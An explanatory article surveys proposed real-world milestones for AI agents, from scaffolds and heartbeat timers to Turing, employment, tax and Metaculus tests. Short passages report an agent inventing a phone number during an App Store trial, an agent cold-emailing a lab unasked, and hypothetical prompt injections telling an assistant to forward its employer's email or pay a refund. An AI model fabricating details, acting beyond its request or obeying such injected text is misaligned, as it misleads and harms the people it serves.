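# Real-world milestones for AI agents: phone calls, emails and other informal tests of general capability

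## What is a real-world milestone for an AI agent?

A real-world milestone for an AI agent is an everyday achievement, named in advance, whose first occurrence people take as a sign of progress in artificial intelligence. Examples include phoning a business, emailing a stranger, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning a profit. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a phone line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most people who propose such milestones want to learn about general capability, the ability to do many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, rather than skill at one task that engineers built the system for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though the term has no agreed exact definition.

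As of December 2026, ordinary consumers can install AI agents that place phone calls and send emails. People disagree about how much this shows about general capability, partly because the model works with a good deal of other software to make a call or send an email, and partly because AI systems have passed many tests that looked less impressive afterwards.

### How an agent acts

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of evaluation methods, uses a spectrum based on five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The programmer Simon Willison prefers a shorter definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

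The loop is simple. A language model on its own only produces text, so a program has to stand between the model and the world. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange between the two. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at a particular restaurant:

1. The program sends the model the request, together with a description of each available tool. One tool might search the web and another might place a phone call, and each description lists the information the tool needs, such as a number to dial.
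2. The model replies with a structured request to use one of the tools, in this case a search for the restaurant's phone number.
3. The program runs the search. The model has no direct part in this step.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, along with the original request and the steps so far.
5. The model either asks for another tool, here the phone call, or writes a final answer to the user.

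Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model gives a final answer, stops to ask the user something, or reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model decides the steps. They call a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. The difference matters for milestones because a workflow's success is very little evidence that the software can cope with anything new. A clinic's reminder system, for example, may dial hundreds of patients a day by following steps that a programmer chose in advance.

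### The scaffold and the heartbeat

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The best-known scaffold of 2026 is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. The user picks an existing model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and OpenClaw lets it run commands, handle files and exchange messages, as Deni Ellis Béchard explained in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* (2026). By May 2026, OpenClaw's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 360,000 stars, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Only five projects on the site had more, though stars measure interest rather than use.

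Much of an OpenClaw scaffold is plain text. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw agents. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one file for the agent's personality, another for long-term memory and a third that serves as an operating manual. The agent can edit all three.

Small choices in a scaffold can decide whether an agent succeeds. Schluntz and Zhang found that a model kept making mistakes with a tool that accepted shortened file paths. The mistakes stopped when they kept the same model but changed the tool to require full paths.

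Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect more systematically by running five models through three scaffolds on the same questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect; when those are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only about 4 to 6 points. One scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, so the organisation of the loop may not explain the whole difference. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. An agent's success or failure at booking a table may therefore reflect its scaffold as well as its model.

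In the restaurant example, a user's message starts the loop. A heartbeat is a timer in the scaffold that starts it without a new message from the user. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the scaffold sends the model a standing message every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, in the place where a user's message would go. The message is an instruction to read a checklist, follow it strictly and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. A sample checklist has the agent scan inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, check in with its owner if nothing else is pending.

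The scaffold normally discards the bare acknowledgements, and the chat history hides the standing messages. An owner who has switched on alerts may therefore see nothing for hours and then receive a message that seems unprompted. The model has answered a prompt, as it always does, but a timer sent the prompt and the owner never saw it. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats* describes a timer similar to OpenClaw's in the company's Hermes agent, and Willison has called running on a schedule a "killer feature" of this class of software.

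Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, shows how much apparently spontaneous behaviour can come from a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from 40 days on the site. OpenClaw agents that joined were instructed to fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry it out. After the site redesigned the checklist at the start of March 2026, daily posting fell by half. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the site made it an explicit step. This is a before-and-after comparison on a live site without a control group, but the shifts in activity closely followed the changes in instructions.

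A heartbeat gives an agent a chance to act, but the agent may not take it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks working with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and few restrictions. An agent could have written its next steps into its own checklist and worked through them at each heartbeat. The agents very rarely or never did this. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty timers during part of the study may explain some of this, but the pattern continued after a software upgrade. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

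### Delegated and self-initiated contact

A heartbeat explains when an agent acted, but not who decided that it should call or email a particular person. The contact is delegated if a user asked for it and self-initiated if the agent chose to make it while pursuing a broader goal.

Béchard's article describes a clear case of the first. He told his OpenClaw agent to set up whatever software it needed to make calls and to ring him when it was ready, then went back to his writing. Some time later he got a call from a Florida number, and a slightly robotic voice introduced itself as his agent. The agent had found and installed the software without being told the steps, which was a real achievement, but the call itself was Béchard's idea.

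Mira, an agent belonging to a member of the Bau Lab, comes closer to the second. Its first-person profile on the lab's site mentions "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". This is thin evidence, because it is unclear whether Mira or its human collaborators wrote the profile, and the profile does not include Mira's instructions. If its owner had told it to introduce itself to the group, the emails would count as delegated.

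Most stories about agents that act unasked lack the evidence needed to show that the agent acted on its own initiative. UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes one agent that contested an insurance denial without a request from its owner and another that opened a dating profile and began to screen matches, but it includes no logs for either. Classifying such a case would require the goal the user set, the standing instructions in the scaffold and a record of the turn in which the agent chose to make contact. Knowing that the agent ran on a timer would not be enough, because an agent can make a delegated call on a schedule or a self-initiated one in the middle of a conversation.

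Some cases fall in between. A user who asks an agent to find a plumber would hardly be surprised if it phoned three, even though the request didn't mention phone calls. But if a user asks for a profitable business and later finds that the agent has written to hundreds of strangers, the user delegated much less of what the agent did.

### Benchmarks and milestones

A formal benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, run the same way on every system. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a research community typically chooses the benchmark as a shared framework for comparing models. GAIA, the test that Starace used, is a formal benchmark with 466 tasks for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. Many of the tasks require web browsing or reading files, and an official program marks the answers right or wrong.

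An informal benchmark is a test stated in ordinary words, without a fixed task set or scoring procedure. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, proposed testing whether a robot can walk into a random house and do the laundry. The house must be someone's actual home that neither the robot nor its developers have seen, though the robot may talk briefly with the owner about where things are. Most people understand the task immediately, but they might disagree about whether a robot that shrank a jumper had passed.

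A milestone is the first time a system does something that someone named beforehand, whether the test was formal or informal. Newman suggested in 2023 that mathematics competitions could provide such milestones. One came in July 2025, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records as a gold-medal-level score.

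### From exams and games to actions in the world

For a long time, most of the famous milestones were games or exams, including olympiads. Newman uses what he calls the "Great Cycle of AI Milestones" to explain why people are dissatisfied with them. Someone proposes a test that seems to have no mechanical solution, so that only an intelligent being could pass it. Someone else writes a program that passes. Because people understand how the program works, they conclude that the test never required intelligence. They then look for a new test, amid complaints about moving goalposts.

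In the early days of computing, people wanted to know whether a machine could reason. Reasoning is hard to measure, so they used chess as a proxy test, an easily scored task that stands in for the ability people care about. Chess seemed to need reasoning, but it turned out that a program could play well by searching through possible moves and applying rules of thumb to the resulting positions, without being able to do anything else.

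In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which people must pass to practise law in most of the United States. Newman inferred, without measuring it, that the model passed because it had memorised an enormous amount of material. He also pointed out that it lacked the long-term memory, sustained reasoning and adherence to facts that a lawyer needs, which is harder to dispute. Clients rarely present a problem with all the relevant facts included, as an exam question does.

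Rejecting a test after a machine has passed it can look like bad faith, and sometimes it probably is. *The AI Progress Paradox* (Newman, 2023) defends the practice on the grounds that nobody could see how chess differed from thinking in general until somebody built a chess program. This seems right about chess, but if people may always decide afterwards that a test was the wrong one, no result can ever count in favour of a machine. To avoid this, Newman proposes naming milestones in advance and basing them on real tasks with economic consequences, which he expects to have fewer unexpectedly easy solutions.

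Newman's main evidence was the driverless car, where progress had repeatedly fallen short of predictions while chess and exam results had exceeded them. He attributed the delay to the variety of situations on real roads, and cited a driverless car that had entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Driverless cars are weaker evidence now than in 2023, because Waymo now runs a paid driverless service in several cities.

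Formal benchmarks have related problems. Epoch AI argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the usual format, short text questions with easily graded answers, is obsolete because models now do too well on it. Scores can also mislead. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train towards. An agent able to do a task may also score poorly because a website required it to prove it was human.

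Their alternative is to give an agent one long task in the real world and read the record of what it did. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. They also found in the record that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

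Other researchers cannot repeat such a trial exactly, and a single run is not enough to rank one model above another. One success also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers report success rates for a given budget wherever they can afford the extra runs. Epoch AI still sees a role for reasoning tests, because an agent may fail a long practical task for any of several reasons.

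## Which actions have been proposed as signs of general capability?

The best-known proposal is passing as a person in conversation. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to answer, with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell the two apart.

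Models now pass this test in its usual form. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56%, about level with the people it competed against, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. A scientific journal published the study in 2026 with a further experiment that gave judges 15 minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that these judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

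The models passed when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

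*What is AGI?*, a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the likely conditions for a harder Turing test, with a $100,000 prize that Hugh Loebner had offered since 1990. A program would have to fool half the judges over 30 minutes and interpret sound and pictures, whereas the recent studies used text alone. But the Turing test now attracts less interest than other measures. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the 2025 result barely made the news. According to Erika Johnson's account, even the UC San Diego academics who argued in 2026 that AGI already exists put the test in the lowest tier of their evidence, below olympiad medals and PhD-level problems.

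People were dissatisfied with the Turing test long before any model passed it. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) summarised complaints that the test was too focused on language and had no grounding in the physical world. Most later proposals replace the conversation with work or study.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the employment test in 2005. In his first version, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. MIRI notes that he then relaxed the test, so that researchers need only show that AI could automate those jobs, whether or not employers use it. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

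The change matters because employment depends on prices, laws and customers' preferences as well as ability. A hotel may keep a receptionist whom a machine could replace, or install a machine that does the job badly. Testing for capability avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what counts as doing the job, because employment statistics no longer provide the answer. MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. These exams would have the same problem as the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed without being able to practise law. MIRI also admitted that probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, so the standard is in one sense higher than human.

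Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives 22 examples from a US list of more than 1,500 jobs. They include computer programmer, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, receptionist, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor. By a rough count, nearly half of the 22 consist largely of dealing with other people.

No AI system has passed the employment test. Language models can do much of a proofreader's or programmer's work, but dishwashing and roofing need capable robots as well. Nilsson's wording doesn't specify how many jobs a system must be able to do, so people could disagree for years about whether one had passed.

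### Robots at school and university

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, proposed the robot college student test in 2012. In MIRI's quotation of the test, a robot must enrol in a human university, take classes the same way people do and get its degree. A degree covers many topics over several years, so the robot would have to keep learning from ordinary teaching, without engineers preparing it for each course.

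Goertzel (2014) considered tests of this kind relatively straightforward measures of human-level AGI, but thought partial progress was much harder to measure. The robot Bina48 illustrates the difficulty. In 2017 it completed a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California, alongside 31 human students, according to Axios' *This robot went to college*. William Barry, who taught the course, had worked with the robot's developers to prepare it, partly to improve its rapport with human classmates. Bina48 had also appeared as a guest speaker in his classes for several years, according to Inside Higher Ed. It is hard to say what fraction of the test this amounts to. One course with a sympathetic teacher is much less than a degree, and the preparation makes it weak evidence even of the ability to complete a single course.

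Since then, exams have probably become the easiest part of the test. Models that solve PhD-level questions should pass most undergraduate exams, but a student also has to find out what the coursework is, work with classmates and keep going for years.

Goertzel was also one of the twelve authors of *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) set out intermediate goals on the way to Nilsson's standard. The article grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in 2009. It borrows from theories of child development, so most of the scenarios resemble stages of an education. The authors count seven scenarios but describe them under six headings:

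| Scenario | What the system must do | Abilities the authors had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones its developers have not seen, from the picture, sound and score | Vision, experimentation, longer-term strategy |
| Preschool | Take part in a real or virtual preschool, with blocks, balls, conversation and acting | Perception, movement, social interaction |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's assessments | Linking text to pictures, judging an author's purpose |
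| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or describe a film in words | Connecting perception with language |
| School | Join a real high-school class as a character on a large screen | Academic progress, understanding other people |
| Coffee | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Planning, coordination, common sense |

Adams and colleagues worried that a collection of narrow programs, with a switch that selected the right one for each task, could pass a long list of tests. They therefore recommended a few dozen related tasks, each fairly broad, in a setting that the developers had not seen in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. As a rough scale, they suggested that a system that did well on tasks covering half of their areas of competence, in several of the scenarios, would justify a claim of very substantial progress, and that one covering 90% would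 be close to general capability.

Unlike most of the other proposals, the school scenario includes measures of the system's effect on other people. Classmates would fill in surveys about its social performance, and researchers might also measure whether its presence helped or hindered the human students' learning.

The paper left most of the tasks and their scoring to later work, so there is no complete set for a system to pass. Some of the expected difficulties have also disappeared. For instance, the school scenario allowed hidden staff to handle speech recognition if necessary, whereas current models can translate speech in real time. The paper acknowledged that its map had a gap in structured social interaction, including negotiation, joint decisions and leadership, which might need more attention.

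### Newman's list: assistants, refunds and gig work

Steve Newman's 2023 list in Second Thoughts is less about education and more about paid work. It includes fixing problems in open-source software, proving new theorems, writing a good novel and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Three entries put an AI system in regular contact with people outside its developer's control.

An AI system meets the executive assistant milestone when many people rely on it to screen their correspondence, answer routine emails, manage appointments and book travel. Newman thought this would require long-term memory, because an assistant must track its employer's preferences, unfinished requests and past dealings with each contact. The assistant would also need to resist manipulation, because a stranger could send a message telling it to ignore its orders and send back a month of the employer's email.

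Several products now do parts of this job. Sacra's *Filip Kozera, CEO of Wordware, on the rise of vibe doing*, an interview from a market-research company, places Lindy, Fyxer and Anthropic's Claude Cowork in a market that includes calendars and meeting preparation. The existence of these products is little evidence of how many owners let them send replies unchecked. An owner who approves every message is using the product as a drafting tool, which is useful but falls short of what Newman described.

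For customer disputes, Newman proposed watching whether businesses let an AI talk to an upset customer and decide on a refund, with no more supervision than a human employee would get. The AI has to respond to what the customer says, so a statistical filter that flags unusual transactions would not count. In 2023 Newman thought businesses could not trust models with such decisions, since a customer might claim to be a wizard whose spell compelled the model to pay. The milestone measures resistance to such tricks only indirectly, because it depends on how much the business trusts the model. A company might withhold authority from a reliable model out of caution, or carelessly grant it too early.

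Online gig work covers a much wider range of tasks. Customers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr hire people for anything from genealogy to video editing, and Newman suggested measuring the percentage of jobs that an AI could complete independently. He saw a serious flaw in this measure. Once AI can do a kind of job cheaply, people will stop advertising it, and the remaining jobs will be the ones AI cannot do, so the percentage could stay low however good the systems became. David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested that changes in the types, numbers and prices of the jobs on offer might still be informative.

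Newman mentioned making money in the real world as a related milestone, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI popularized a version of it in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*.

Newman later asked a group of researchers, founders and investors why everyday tasks were so difficult for AI. In his essay about their discussion, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, on Am I Stronger Yet?, he partly blames benchmarks, which measure whatever is easy to measure and leave out much of what people do at work, such as deciding when to ask for help.

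### A small business's taxes

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, proposed a more specific office task in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The agent would have to collect receipts from different websites, work out what was missing, email people to "hassle for invoices", complete the form and send it to the US tax authority.

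Patel was responding to a bolder forecast from Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who had told him they expected reliable agents of this kind by the end of 2026. A user would tell the agent to do their taxes. It would search the user's email, shopping orders and work messages, write to people for invoices and decide which costs were business expenses, asking for approval only in doubtful cases.

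He gave several reasons for betting against them. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt a task and rewarding success, which is slow and expensive if each attempt takes two hours. Models also have far fewer recordings of people using computers to learn from than they have text. Ideas that look simple in retrospect have often taken years to get working.

These points reflected a broader doubt about whether models can learn on the job. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, and found that a model would pick up his preferences during a session and lose them afterwards. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argued that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job, because the work changes from day to day. A reply in the newsletter Interconnects disputed the importance of this, arguing that larger versions of current systems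 would end up with something indistinguishable from human learning.

People also disagree about what passing the tax test would mean. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress, commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the tax milestone corresponds roughly to the scenario's "superhuman coder", which helps speed up AI research. Patel drew a more modest conclusion. He expected AI to manage the taxes about four years before it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, which he again gave even odds of happening by 2032.

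By early December 2026, the Anthropic researchers' forecast had less than a month left to come true. The show notes of The Accounting Podcast link to Perplexity's announcement of Computer for Taxes, but the announcement is not evidence that the product has passed Patel's test. That test requires a complete return, including the documents the business lacked at the start, and a comparison with a competent manager's work.

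### A job chosen by a judge

At the start of 2026, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The candidate gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software, and a judge designs a work assignment lasting several days. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional, who can sit the same test.

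Ng kept Turing's rule that the judge can choose anything. Developers can tune a model to a formal benchmark, but not to an assignment they have not seen. He dropped the requirement to deceive, noting that programs in the Loebner competition needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He saw more value in measuring useful work.

The training period is also important because Ng's candidate has to learn a job in front of the judge. This is close to the ability that Patel thought was missing, and Nilsson had wanted systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. But Ng did not specify how many assignments or judges a pass would require. A system that performed well in one call centre would have shown only that it could learn one job, and a judge who chose software testing might reach a different verdict from one who chose sales.

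Ng mentioned a competition only as a possibility. He added that it would be "a good thing" if every system fell short, because companies had begun to set a much lower bar for AGI and claim that it was near, which was misleading students and chief executives.

Some researchers object to using a human worker as the standard. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, summarises a 2026 article in *Science* that proposes asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of whether it can match or replace a person. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but it is less helpful for judging how general a system is, since a system can suit one role perfectly and be useless in another.

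### Why contact with people recurs

Few of these proposals were meant to test phone calls or emails, but most include dealing with people. One reason is that the tests were taken from jobs, and many jobs consist largely of dealing with people. Another is that other people have things or information the agent needs. A supplier has the invoice, a customer knows what went wrong with the order, and the householder in the coffee test knows where the coffee is. For an agent without a body, asking someone is also one of the few ways to get anything done in the physical world.

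Contact with people also makes a test harder to pass by rote. Adams and colleagues listed the influence of "other agents" among the features of a good test environment. A person may misunderstand, change the subject, answer a week late or lie, so a developer cannot write out the conversation beforehand. Newman's refund test depends on this unpredictability.

Getting one missing invoice, a small part of Patel's test, already requires a surprising number of abilities. Suppose a bakery's bank statement shows that it paid $1,840 to an oven-repair firm in March, but the bakery has no invoice for the work. The agent has to:

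1. Notice the gap. It must compare payments with invoices, and realise that one payment may cover two invoices or an invoice under another company name. Otherwise it will ask for a document that the bakery already has.
2. Find the right person. The bakery's email may contain only the address of the engineer who mended the oven, while someone in the firm's office keeps the invoices.
3. Choose a channel. The firm may have a customer website from which the agent can download the invoice without troubling anyone. If not, an email leaves a record and lets the firm attach the document, but a small firm may be quicker to answer the phone.
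4. Explain the request. The firm needs the date, the amount and the name of the customer. It also needs some reason to believe that the message really comes on the bakery's behalf.
5. Wait. A reply may take days. The model does nothing in the meantime, so the scaffold has to store the open request and wake the agent at a sensible time.
6. Follow up. The firm might send a quotation by mistake, or promise to look on Monday. The agent has to work out what is still missing and ask for that, instead of sending the original message again.
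7. Know when to stop. The errand is over when the correct invoice arrives. If the firm has closed or will not answer, the agent should tell the bakery's owner and not send a tenth reminder.

Newman's group found similar difficulties in planning a child's summer activities, where someone has to decide what to ask each camp and family, when to follow up, and when to assume something instead of checking. For a language model, writing the message is probably the easiest part of the invoice errand. An agent could write a good message and still fail by sending it to the wrong person or losing track of a pending reply.

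None of these proposals treats an unprompted call or email as a sign of general capability by itself, though someone may have suggested it elsewhere. Contact with people is mainly part of larger tests, and the agent often does not start it. In Ng's example, customers ring the call centre. Newman's assistant spends much of its time on messages that other people have sent, and the coffee robot knocks on a stranger's door because researchers put it there. Patel's test comes closest to rewarding an agent's initiative. The owner asks only for the taxes, so the agent has to decide for itself to email the oven-repair firm, but it gets no credit for the email unless it does the taxes properly.

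## How can a milestone be worded so that people agree when it is met?

Steve Newman proposed four criteria for a good milestone in his 2023 essay for Second Thoughts. The milestone should:

1. have a clear definition and be easy to evaluate;
2. indicate real impact on the economy and society;
3. measure the ability in question directly, without a proxy test; and
4. leave no room for degenerate solutions, which meet the wording of a test without the ability that its designers cared about.

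Satisfying all four at once is hard. A milestone about practising law would be closer to what people want to know than the bar exam, but someone would have to decide what counts as practising it well. Counting the workers AI has displaced from a job gives a clear number, but employers may automate the job too late or too early, as with Nilsson's original employment test.

Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations written by a program called Racter. Published in 1984, it would meet a milestone that asked only for the first published work of fiction by an AI. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." Racter was a simple program built for this one purpose, and Newman thinks the book attracted readers only because a computer had written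 it.

He sees the same weakness in any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" when X is broad. The first case may be a fluke, or the definition may be loose enough to include something trivial. For scientific discoveries, he would therefore exclude results that journals publish because it is novel for an AI to produce them, and he considers several results in different fields much stronger evidence than one.

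Sales figures would not have solved the Racter problem, because people might buy a book written by an AI out of curiosity. The same objection applies to one of the 18 possible definitions of AGI that Yitz lists in *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, which requires a book of at least 200 pages, written from a prompt of one paragraph or less, to reach the New York Times bestseller list. Newman rejects commercial success as a measure for this reason and asks for a novel with conventional merits, which somebody has to judge.

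### Tests that spoil themselves

The flaw Newman saw in measuring gig work also affects other tests based on real work. Many open-source software projects publish a list of requested improvements, called "issues", and anyone may submit code to resolve one. LangChain, a popular project for building AI applications, had 1,654 open issues when he wrote. Issues range from fixing a typing error to work that would take experts years. To resolve a typical one, an AI system has to understand the request, study the existing code, plan a change, test it and explain it to the project's maintainers.

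The percentage of open issues that an AI system can resolve is a clear and useful measure that can show partial progress, but it falls as developers use the system to resolve those issues. Suppose a project has 1,000 open issues and the best model can resolve 300 of them, for a score of 30%. Once developers use the model to resolve those 300, its score falls to zero because it can do none of the 700 that remain. A better model that could have resolved 400 of the original 1,000 then scores 14%, because only 100 of those are still open.

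Newman calls milestones like this "self-polluting". Attempts to make money have the same problem, because competitors with the same AI will take any opportunity it makes easy.

David Glazer suggested instead measuring the percentage of closed issues that AI resolved without human help. This avoids the shrinking pool, but it measures all the widely available tools together, some time after the fact, so it cannot assess a particular new model. Newman considered another option, freezing a list of issues and using it for years, impractical. The maintainers, who decide whether a solution is good enough, cannot be frozen along with the issues, and solutions would leak into the training data of later models.

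Newman thought only two milestones on his list met every criterion: doing the laundry in a stranger's house and excelling at the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The Putnam is a surprising choice because a competition is a proxy for mathematical research.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has tried to turn general AI into a question with a definite answer. The best-known version is by Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The prediction market Manifold copied its conditions in full for a market of its own, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must be able to:

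- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- control suitable robotic equipment to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from instructions that people can read;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject; and
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with only one answer to each.

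The system must also be "unified". For instance, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress on the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of narrow programs, which Adams and colleagues also worried about in 2012.

The model kit is a good choice in some ways, because it has many small parts and an observer can see whether the car is complete. But the exam and programming conditions are formal benchmarks, so developers can train towards them. They could also train a robot on that particular Ferrari, because the conditions don't rule out practice. A single success is enough for both the assembly and the Turing test, although the Turing test condition says that the system must pass "reliably".

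The question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions, a system's developers say confidently and credibly that it could meet them, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote. A developer's statement would avoid the need for a robot demonstration, but the developer has an obvious interest in the answer.

Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. Yitz's list gives its four conditions under another name: passing a less demanding Turing test, scoring 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, scoring in the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT (a US university admissions test), and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted all but the Atari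 game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 with one condition each, but the question requires a single system to meet all four. A current model could probably meet the three he counted.

Both questions were still open in October 2026. The median forecast for general AI was November 2030, down from October 2033 a year before. Over the same period, the forecast for weakly general AI moved only from August to September 2027. This may be because the easier question now depends mainly on whether anybody runs the right test on an old Atari game, rather than on how fast AI is improving.

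Precise conditions can make a question differ from what people thought it was about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors on prediction markets who were right about events but lost their money on a technicality.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Another approach is to write looser conditions and appoint judges. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks. Marcus is a scientist and a prominent critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the following by the end of 2027:

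1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
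7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; and
10. convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robot hardware.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary bet at these 10:1 odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. But both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the winner only chooses where the $22,000 goes.

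A panel that both sides accept will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone, and can take months. They will judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources; the bet's suggested figures are $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can therefore count even if no company has tried it, which would remove the difficulty with the Atari game. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

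Giving a judge discretion helps with questions that have no single right answer. One reader pointed out that people disagree about whether a character dies at the end of *No Country for Old Men*. Marcus replied that, if he were a judge, he would accept an answer that gave reasons for each side. But discretion also leaves a lot unsettled. Another reader of Marcus and Brundage complained that 10,000 lines of code could mean an operating system's core or something far easier. A third said the bet was open to cherry-picking, since a system might write one sound legal brief by luck.

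The mathematics task has since become much more exact. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, a footnote limited the test to proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, with some allowance for extra reading. The system must convert 20 papers from different areas and succeed on all of them, whereas the other tasks don't specify how many attempts must succeed.

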